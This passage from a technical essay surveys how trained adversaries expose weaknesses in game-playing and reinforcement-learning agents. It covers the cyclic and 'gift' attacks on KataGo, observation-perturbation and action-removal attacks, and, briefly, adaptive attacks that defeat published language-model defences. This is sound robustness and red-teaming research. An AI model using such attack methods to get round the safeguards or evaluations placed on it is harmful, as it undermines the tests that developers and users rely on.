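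The exploit relied on how computers score a finished game. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and the game ended when both players passed. Human players would then remove the adversary's dead stones, which could not avoid capture, and the agent would win. The software's rules left these stones on the board and scored the game for the adversary. Until the end, the agent's network gave the agent a high probability of winning. The result is a valid lower bound on exploitability under the software's rules, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do under the rules people use.

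In chess, the adversary beat a version of the agent trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary failed because it had nothing to learn from. An adversary with random weights almost never beats a competent agent, and if it loses every game, it can't tell from the results which moves were better. If such an adversary wins one game in a million, it has about a 10% chance of winning at all in its first 100,000 games.

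The chess agent could beat the chess program Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, so an ordinary chess program was probably a tougher test than the adversary trained to beat it. Timbers and colleagues suggest training the adversary's network first on games that the agent plays against itself, so that it starts with a rough estimate of which positions are good.

Training did not guarantee a best response, even against a very weak opponent. The trained adversary still drew about 10% of its games against an agent that played random chess moves.

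### Current practice

Some researchers now train several adversaries and report the best result as a lower bound. Holeček and Lisý train ten PPO adversaries for each seat in 13-card Goofspiel and 5-by-5 Battleship, for 3,000 steps each. They test each adversary in 100,000 games, then add the highest averages for the two seats to estimate NashConv.

The maximum of the ten results is a better choice than the average. Both are valid lower bounds, up to sampling error, but the maximum is tighter whenever the runs differ. Taking the highest result adds a small upward bias, about 0.005 with 100,000 games and payoffs between −1 and 1. Re-evaluating the selected run on fresh games would remove this bias.

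Extra runs help most when training succeeds or fails by chance. If each run has a 30% chance of finding an exploit, ten independent runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But ten adversaries of the same type, trained with the same budget, may all fail for the same reason, such as having no wins to learn from in chess. Extra runs help much less in that case.

Holeček and Lisý call their figure a "budgeted lower bound" and warn against comparing it with exact values or with results from other budgets. They do compare agents tested with the same budget. In Goofspiel, for example, their method scored 0.17, and the same learning algorithm without simulated games scored 0.36. This is reasonable evidence that their agents are harder to exploit, but it assumes that the adversaries fell short of a best response by similar amounts against both. If one agent's weaknesses are harder to learn,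 the true order could be reversed. The reported margins of error do not cover this possibility, because they reflect only the variation among ten trained copies of each agent.

A falling estimate during an agent's training is ambiguous for the same reason. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a separate DQN adversary for each seat in a three-player version. The adversaries won about 1 unit a round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder to find. The paper therefore calls its figure a lower bound that a better adversary might exceed.

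A negative exploitability estimate shows that the adversary's training fell short, because true exploitability is never negative. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) obtained negative estimates for some agents in Blotto, a game about dividing resources between contests. They explain that their PPO adversaries provide only lower bounds.

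Evaluators can also check an adversary's training on agents whose exploitability they already know. Ding trained DQN adversaries against exact equilibrium strategies in two small, randomly generated games. The true exploitability was 0, and the adversaries scored −0.027 and −0.082. Ding concludes that DQN approximates the best response well, a fair conclusion for games of that size.

The accuracy did not carry over to the video games. *Boxing* is symmetric, so an adversary that merely copied the agent's strategy would average 0. The adversary trained against the best *Boxing* agent scored −90 points a game, at least 90 points short of a best response, so it was a very weak test of that agent. Ding nevertheless presents adversary scores of zero or below as a demonstration that an agent cannot be exploited.

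Ding also repeated the tests in five of the games, giving the adversaries five times as much training. The agents were still hard to exploit in four of them, but not in the basketball game *Double Dunk*.

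## What does it show when no exploit is found?

A failed search shows that one method, with a certain amount of computing power, did not find a strategy that beats the agent. Whether this is evidence that other adversaries would also fail depends on how often the method finds exploits that exist. The Go program KataGo is an unusually well-documented case. Researchers have attacked it repeatedly since 2022 while its developer repaired it, and several versions that withstood one adversary lost to the next.

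Before each move, KataGo searches a tree of possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Its strength depends on how many search steps, called visits, it makes per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

After KataGo came out in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games. Their three years of play amounted to a large search for exploits, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them ever exploited the two flaws that trained adversaries found in 2022.

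### How Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Like the adversaries of Timbers and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' adversary used the fixed agent's own network to choose that agent's moves during tree search. Wang and colleagues mostly used a version that drew each of KataGo's moves directly from the network's probabilities, as if KataGo did no search. A more faithful version ran KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, which multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

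The chess adversary of Timbers and colleagues probably lacked early wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues used a curriculum to give their adversary such wins. It first played an early version of KataGo from the program's published training history. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more. KataGo's training method also makes the network predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, so the adversary could learn something even from games it lost.

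The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere, and KataGo then passed too early. The adversary passed too and won because the computer scoring rules left its dead stones on the board, as in Timbers and colleagues' Go test.

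Wang and colleagues patched this flaw with a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had legal moves outside territory it could not lose. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched program, so an evaluator who ran no further tests could have reported a perfect record.

They trained a second adversary against the patched program instead, for 2,223 GPU-days, about 109 times as long as the first. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 95.7% when the program used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3%. Even at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home computers, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

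This adversary used a cyclic attack. It lured KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, so it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go in general. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, using the same attack without a computer's help.

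### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the second adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

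Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest with later networks and two further defences. They used the same attack method, usually starting from one of the earlier adversaries. The table shows their main results, together with the earlier ones. The last column divides all the computing behind an adversary, including the training of the network it started from, by the computing behind the program it attacked. (For the original adversary, Wang and colleagues had put this share at 14%, but Tseng and colleagues' revised estimate is 10%.)

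| Defence | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
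| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic, early start | 512 | 81% | 5% |
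| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic, late start | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer network | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversaries always used 600 visits, slightly more than the program's 512 in some rows, but the extra search does not explain those wins. The adversaries in the three other 512-visit rows still won 13% to 29% of their games when they used no search.

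The "gift" attack was a new kind of exploit in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the second adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift adversary and the newest cyclic adversary to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0% (no wins in 200 games). Tseng and colleagues then trained Wang's retrained adversary from 2023 for another 293 GPU-days. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits with a larger, longer ring.

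Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer network from scratch to test whether the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional design, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. Each layer of a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The network won two of three games against professional players. It still lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played it, and 78% at 65,536 visits after the adversary had trained against it. The relative compute is above 100% here only because the transformer's training was so short. The adversary's retraining alone took 409 GPU-days, about three-quarters of what the transformer had needed.

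### The rounds in which the adversary stalled

The clearest evidence on failed searches comes from the nine-round defence. In each round, the program trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved program, starting from its own network from the previous round. Over the nine rounds, training the program took 282 GPU-days and training the adversary took 5,114.

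Tseng and colleagues increased the program's number of visits as the adversary improved, so the highest number reached shows how far the adversary progressed.

| Round | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Program's visits at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 1,005 | 512 |

In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversary did especially badly whenever the program used 16 or more visits. Round 5 alone would have been good evidence for the defence, because a method that had already beaten earlier versions used 862 GPU-days, about 70 times as many as that round's defence, and stalled.

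The ninth-round adversary then beat all nine versions of the program, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues guess that versions 5, 6 and 8 were no more robust than version 9, and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. They allow that those versions may have taken longer to attack, since the adversary's win rate rose faster in round 9. But they also changed several training settings early in that round, which may account for the faster rise.

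Two other rounds came close to the same false result. In round 4, the adversary moved from an easier opponent to the new version of the program at 64 visits, won 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. More practice against the easier opponent raised its win rate only to 5%. Tseng and colleagues then restarted against the new version at 4 visits and gradually increased the number of visits, which worked. In round 7, they had planned to stop after 200 million training steps, but the win rate began to climb faster at 190 million, so they let the run continue to 372 million.

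According to Tseng and colleagues, Wang's second adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. If training had stopped during that period, the search for an exploit would have failed, even though the program loses 97% of its games to the finished adversary.

Tseng and colleagues' ninth-round adversary won 59% of its games against version 9 at 4,096 visits. They also trained two adversaries against version 9 without using any of the earlier versions as practice opponents. Both did well at 512 visits, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5% of their games, and their training had levelled off. If these two had been the only tests, version 9 would have looked fairly safe at 4,096 visits.

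### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since made Go networks stronger and less prone to the original errors, but this does not show that a new search for exploits would fail. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the problem unsolved because ring positions combine so many features that some configurations will always be missing from the training data.

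*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. Losing almost a quarter of games is still a serious weakness. An adversary trained against the mixed network might win more, since retraining the adversary raised its win rate against every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested.

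In 2026, KataGo released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they give significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed and misread complicated fights less often, but stronger play is poor evidence of robustness. As Tseng and colleagues' transformer trained, it became a better player but also lost more often to the original cyclic adversary.

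### What can a compute-limited claim support?

Go is too complex for perfect play to be within reach, so a strong enough opponent can always beat a program such as KataGo, if only by training for much longer. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much compute their attack on KataGo took, as well as how often it won. Asking how much compute it takes to find an exploit is more useful than asking whether one exists.

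Tseng and colleagues turn this into a definition of robustness. In slightly simplified form, let $C_q(\pi)$ be the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins at least a share $q$ of its games against the agent $\pi$ while using no more computing per move than the agent does:

$$C_q(\pi)=\min\{\text{compute}(T)\;:\;\text{training method } T \text{ produces such an adversary}\}.$$

$C_q$ is a minimum over all training methods, so each successful attack gives an upper bound on it. For version 9 at 4,096 visits, the ninth-round adversary shows that $C_{0.5}$ is at most 7,337 GPU-days. A failed attack gives no lower bound, because another method might have succeeded with less compute. The adversary that reached 4% at 4,096 visits had used 1,401 GPU-days, which shows only that this particular run was not enough.

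A developer can still defend the modest claim that a stated method with a stated amount of computing found no exploit. This is somewhat useful if real attackers have similar methods and computing. The defences did make the known attacks harder. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, while the ninth-round adversary had more than three times as much training and won 59% against version 9.

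However, attackers can build on earlier attacks, so the difficulty of discovering an exploit no longer protects the agent once someone has published it. Beating the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days of extra training, only 0.7% of the computing used to train that network, because the training started from an existing adversary. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never played in training. One of Tseng's co-authors studied records of the larger-ring attack, then beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, without computer help.

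The more pessimistic reading is that the next search will probably overturn any claim of this kind, as has happened repeatedly with KataGo. These reversals don't all count equally against failed searches. The patched program's 1,000 straight wins, the 50 straight wins in May 2023 and the low win rates against the May 2024 network all came from replaying an adversary that had trained against an earlier version. Such a test can show that a developer has fixed a known exploit, but it involves little search for new ones. The stalled rounds are much stronger evidence for pessimism, because in those rounds the adversary had trained against the same version it failed to beat.

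In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, Wu gives a reason to expect more reversals. He explains that there are an enormous number of different ring situations, and that an adversary has little incentive to look for others once it has one that works. He expects any particular adversary to find one or two flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and miss the many others. If he is right, patching the flaws one adversary found fixes only a small part of the problem.

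The two readings are compatible. The modest claim is about a search that has already taken place, so it stays true even if a better search later finds an exploit. On the pessimistic reading, developers should not use that claim to predict what a better search would find. How much a failed search should reassure a developer depends on the search's detection rate, which is the probability that it finds an exploit when there is one.

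Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that an agent has a serious exploit, but a search finds none. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the exploit exists despite this result.

| Detection rate of the search | Probability of an exploit after the search fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 67% | 75% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 99% | 8% |

In three of Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, the adversary stalled against a version that a later adversary beat, which suggests that this kind of training finds an existing exploit about two-thirds of the time. The rate is probably lower against a program that searches heavily, since the two adversaries trained separately against version 9 both failed at 4,096 visits. At a rate of two-thirds, an evaluator who was 90% confident that an exploit exists should still be about 75% confident after one failed attempt of the same kind.

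### Making a failed search more informative

An evaluator can estimate a search's detection rate by running it on agents known to be exploitable. Tseng and colleagues did this, in effect, when they started an adversary from a copy of KataGo's network and trained it against the original program. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other runs had shown clear progress. The adversary might have improved eventually, but the original program loses 97% of its games to a known attack, so a similar failure from the same starting point would be almost no evidence that another program is robust.

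Controls of this kind are biased because they can only use exploits that some search has already found. Planting flaws avoids this bias. One team trains copies of the agent to blunder in certain rare situations, and a second team searches those copies without knowing the situations. If the second team finds all ten planted flaws, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the method detects at least 74% of flaws of that kind. Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so the planted set should include some that the search misses. Otherwise, the evaluator learns little about the search's limits.

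The starting point of a search affects which exploits it finds. Training from an early adversary produced the gift attack, but that attack weakened when KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Most of the adversaries that beat programs using heavy search had started from later networks that could already play a cyclic attack, though one adversary that started this way failed to beat such programs. Tseng and colleagues cannot say how much of the difference came from the starting network, the curriculum, the amount of training or chance. An evaluator should therefore vary the starting points and curricula instead of repeating a single setup.

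The attacker's training settings matter too, and the best ones depend on the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement learning agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against each defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against the others. An attacker tuned against one agent may therefore fail against another only because its settings are wrong for that agent, which makes the second agent look robust. Earlier studies tried fewer attackers, such as 30, 50 or 216, and often did not report which settings they searched.

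It also helps to attack weakened versions of the agent. Tseng and colleagues could do this by reducing KataGo's visits, and every version they examined was beatable at very low visits. An adversary that wins 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096 has found a flaw that extra search mostly hides. Such a result is a reason to keep looking for exploits, since some adversaries that trained only against programs using up to 512 visits later won at 65,536. Finding no exploit at any strength would be more reassuring, provided the same method succeeds on the controls.

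Faults in the search for an exploit can look like robustness to someone who reads only the adversary's final win rate. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging many games out to the move limit, at one point 59% of them, and the software was then scoring the unfinished boards. They stopped this by counting those games as worse than a loss. In another run, the adversary did better in training than in testing because KataGo's settings differed between the two.

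A report of a failed search should therefore state the total compute used, including the training behind any network it started from. It should also list every run, the settings and starting points tried, and the results on the controls, and say whether the win rate was still rising when training stopped. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it to save money, so its 75% win rate probably understates what the method could achieve. A flat curve is only slightly better evidence that a method has reached its limit, since Wang's second adversary improved abruptly after a long period of little progress.

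The same problem is harder for agents built on language models, because an attacker can send them almost any text, while a Go player never has more than 362 legal moves. Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks, which resembles replaying an old adversary against a patched KataGo. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low attack success rate reported for a defended agent in 2026 should therefore carry little weight unless the testers designed their attacks for that defence and showed that the same methods succeed against agents with known weaknesses.

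## What does an exploitability figure leave out?

Even an exact exploitability figure can mislead, because it is a single number for one version of an agent, playing one game against opponents who aim only to lower its average payoff.

### When one losing line counts as much as resigning

Go involves no chance and, under the usual rules, no draws, so perfect play wins from one of the two seats. A deterministic agent in that seat either beats every opponent or loses to at least one. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent's exploitability is therefore either 0 or 2.

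Suppose an agent loses only if the adversary plays one particular sequence of 40 moves. With 30 legal moves each time, there are about $10^{59}$ sequences, so an opponent who moves at random will practically never play it. The agent's exploitability is still 2, the same as for an agent that resigns on its first move. If the agent plays from the other seat, a perfect opponent always wins, so every agent there has an exploitability of 0, including the one that resigns.

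Exploitability is finer-grained for agents that randomise. If the agent made its mistake in only 1% of the games in which the adversary played the losing line, its exploitability would be 0.02.

Tseng and colleagues measure robustness by the computing needed to train a winning adversary. For deterministic agents, this is more useful than exploitability because it distinguishes an agent that resigns, which anyone can beat without training, from an agent with one well-hidden mistake.

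In a game small enough to solve, the evaluator can also make the adversary err at random. If each of the adversary's chosen moves has a 5% chance of being replaced by another, and a single replacement ruins the exploit, the adversary completes all 40 moves in about 13% of games. The agent's exploitability is then about 0.26, while that of the agent that resigns is still 2. This is no harder to calculate than the original figure, because the errors change only the transition probabilities in the adversary's MDP.

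### Opponents that sabotage themselves

An adversary in a zero-sum game gains by hurting the agent, but players in a cooperative game share a payoff, so an adversary that minimises the agent's payoff also minimises its own. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They saw it in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve dishes for a shared score. Two earlier methods rewarded agents for scoring badly with unfamiliar partners, and the agents learned to block the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish.

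A worst case of this kind cannot separate good agents from bad ones. Lauffer and colleagues tested seven agents in a game where players earn rewards for picking up coins of matching colours. An unrestricted adversary held all seven to a score of 0 by collecting nothing.

Their remedy is to consider only rational adversaries, meaning those whose strategy is a best response to at least one possible partner. If $u_1$ is the agent's payoff and $u_2$ the adversary's, the worst case becomes

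$$\min_{\sigma}\,u_1(\pi,\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_2(\pi',\sigma)=\max_{\sigma'}u_2(\pi',\sigma')\ \text{ for some } \pi'.$$

In a zero-sum game this condition changes nothing, because the worst adversary is already a best response to the agent itself.

In a small example, the partner has an action E that gives both players −1 whatever the agent does, so every agent's guaranteed payoff is −1. A rational adversary never plays E. Against an agent that always plays A, it plays D, which would be the right choice if the agent played B. The agent can learn from that loss to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against every rational partner.

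To find rational adversaries in larger games, Lauffer and colleagues train the adversary only to maximise its own score when playing with a helper program. The helper learns to play so that the adversary picks up habits that hurt the fixed agent. In one Overcooked kitchen, a fixed agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the rational adversary. The agent's strategy relied on both players circling the kitchen clockwise, but the adversary went the other way and neither moved aside.

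These searches can also miss weaknesses. In the coin game, an agent trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against one kind of rational adversary. A second kind, which looked for behaviour that another partner could handle but the agent could not, cut its score to 0.16. Training an adversary only approximates a best response, so the adversary may be slightly irrational, and a score such as 4.6 is not a strict bound on the rational worst case.

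Whether to exclude sabotage depends on who the agent will meet. For a self-driving car, the rational worst case is a reasonable test of how the car copes with drivers with unfamiliar habits. But it leaves out drivers who are willing to crash, so the developer also needs the unrestricted figure.

### Attackers with other powers

A poker agent's exploitability doesn't account for adversaries who can make the agent misread its own cards. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied an adversary that leaves the true state $s$ unchanged but shows the agent a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set, such as all sensor readings close to the true ones.

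If the agent is fixed and has no memory, this adversary also faces an MDP. Its actions are the false observations, and the transition probabilities are

$$P^{\pi}(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the next state depends on $s$. If there are few enough states to list, a computer can find the exact worst case the same way it would for an ordinary opponent.

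Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give an example on a small grid with a target and several traps. The adversary shifted the agent's apparent position by one square, which made the agent run into a trap repeatedly. The agent's strategy was optimal and stored in a table, so the weakness did not come from a neural network misjudging its input. A strategy with eight memory states, computed for this particular adversary, almost eliminated the damage because past observations help reveal the true position.

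Simulated robots have too many states to list, so researchers train the attacker. The table shows results from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) for Ant, a four-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. The attackers could change each of the 111 numbers the robot observes by at most 0.15. The figures are average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Agent | No attack | Strongest 2020 attack | Zhang and colleagues' trained attacker | Sun and colleagues' attacker |
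|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Trained to react little to small changes | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Trained against Zhang and colleagues' attacker | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Trained against Sun and colleagues' attacker | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The 2020 attack almost stopped the standard agent, and the later attack by Sun and colleagues made it walk backwards. The later attack also pushed the second-row agent's average below zero, although that agent had looked fairly robust after the 2020 attack. Sun and colleagues' attacker learns only which action to trick the agent into, which takes eight numbers per step instead of 111. A separate calculation, which needs access to the agent's network, finds a change to the observations that produces this action. In theory, both trained attackers would find the worst case if their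 training were perfect, so optimisation error left the older one at least 1,708 points short of the worst case against the standard agent.

Newer attacks are not always stronger. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested eight training methods on three simulated robots. They ran 2,328 attackers with different settings against each agent, which took about 1,382 processor-hours per agent. The 2020 attack did the most damage to 13 of the 24 agents, Zhang and colleagues' trained attacker to eight, and Sun and colleagues' attacker to three, though many of the differences were small.

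*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked frozen copies of DreamerV3, an agent that sees camera images and carries a memory from one frame to the next. The attack first finds 32 patterns of pixel changes that lower the agent's own estimate of its future reward, then blends them smoothly over time. It cut the agent's score from 952 to 704 in a walking task and from 21 to 3 in the video game Pong, while Sun and colleagues' method lowered the scores only to 787 and 17. Each figure comes from five episodes, and an attack from 2020 reached 7 in Pong, so these results don't show steady progress over time.

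Proofs can replace this search, but the simplest bound is very loose. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the agent's loss is at most a constant times the largest change that an attacker can cause in its action probabilities. Andam and colleagues corrected an error in that constant. If each step multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.99, and rewards are between −1 and 1, the corrected constant is 20,000. The agent can then earn at most 100 points, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if the attacker can change its action probabilities by no more than 0.05 percentage points. Smoothing certificates can be tighter, but they require the agent to act on noisy observations.

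An attacker might also take actions away. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied an attacker that removes one legal action before the agent chooses, as a broken motor or a withdrawn software interface would. If the attacker sees the whole state and the agent is frozen, the attacker's problem is also an MDP, in which the agent divides its probability among the remaining actions. In Leduc poker, a learned pattern of removals cut a frozen agent's average payoff per hand from +0.05 to −0.58. The attacker learned this pattern against agents that were still training, so a pattern tailored to the frozen agent might do more damage.

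How much an agent suffers from losing actions depends heavily on which actions are removed. In a chase game on a grid, always removing "up" did not hurt the fleeing agent, because it learned to take another route. Random removals cut its score from 0.70 to 0.04, and learned removals cut it to −0.58. *Admissable* (2026) considers a different adversary, one that withholds a sensor reading instead of changing it.

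A developer can compute or estimate a separate figure for each power an adversary might have, but those figures do not bound the damage from several powers together. Suppose a robot can avoid an obstacle by braking or swerving. If an attacker disables its brakes, it swerves, and if an attacker blinds the side camera it needs for swerving, it brakes. If both attacks happen at once, it crashes. An evaluator who expects both has to give the adversary both powers in the same MDP.

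### The tested agent and the deployed agent

An exploitability figure applies to one set of network weights, and two runs of the same training method can produce agents that differ greatly in robustness. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents in each setup, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. Andam and colleagues discarded agents that did badly against 40 attackers and reported the most robust of the rest. A developer who trains a single agent with one of these methods will probably get a less robust agent than the published one.

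Retraining can change an agent's worst case without changing its score on a familiar test. The last two agents in the Ant table scored almost the same against Zhang and colleagues' attacker, 3,765 and 3,694. Against Sun and colleagues' attacker, they scored 220 and 2,986.

If an update changes the agent only slightly, the old figure can still provide a bound. Suppose the update shifts a total probability of at most $\delta$ from some actions to others at every information state, and the agent makes at most $T$ moves. Then, against any adversary, the old and new versions can be paired so that they play identical games with probability at least $1-T\delta$. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the guaranteed payoff changes by at most $2T\delta$, which is 0.08 for 40 moves and $\delta=0.001$. The developer must check $\delta$ at every information state the adversary could reach, since a comparison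 on ordinary positions might miss a state where the agent changed more.

This bound doesn't help when a deterministic agent's search budget changes, because a single changed move makes $\delta$ equal to 1. Against the same adversary, KataGo's results varied widely with its number of visits. A developer who tests an agent with a long thinking time and deploys it with a short one therefore needs a new figure. Changing the rules can alter both the guaranteed payoff and the game value. The Go exploit that Timbers and colleagues found, for example, depended on how the software scored dead stones.

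An agent that keeps learning after deployment has no fixed exploitability figure. When Kujur let the Leduc agent keep training while the attacker removed actions, the agent's average fell to −2.65 a hand, compared with −0.58 for the frozen agent. The opponent was also learning, so it could adapt to the agent's missing actions.

### What an average hides

Suppose an adversary can attack a trading agent in two ways.

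| Attack | Agent's loss | Average loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 in every game | 2 | 2 |
| Rare | 1,000 in one game in 1,000, otherwise nothing | 1 | 100 |

The best response is the steady attack, so the agent's guaranteed payoff is −2. This figure is correct, but it does not show the rare attack, which would matter far more to a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost 1,000.

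The evaluator can look for such attacks by changing the payoff. If the payoff is −1 when the agent loses 1,000 or more and 0 otherwise, the best response becomes the rare attack, and the guaranteed payoff is −0.001. The same algorithms solve this version, as they did for the breach probability in the guarded computer system. If losses build up over a game, the state must also include the running total, which makes the MDP larger. Another option is conditional value at risk, shown in the last column of the table.

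Published robustness results can obscure rare failures even more than an ordinary average does. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of episodes. An agent that scores 5,000 in 80% of episodes and −1,000 in the rest has an ordinary mean of 3,800 but an interquartile mean of 5,000. One of their walking agents scored 4,849 under attack with a standard deviation of 2,002, so it probably scored much lower in some episodes.
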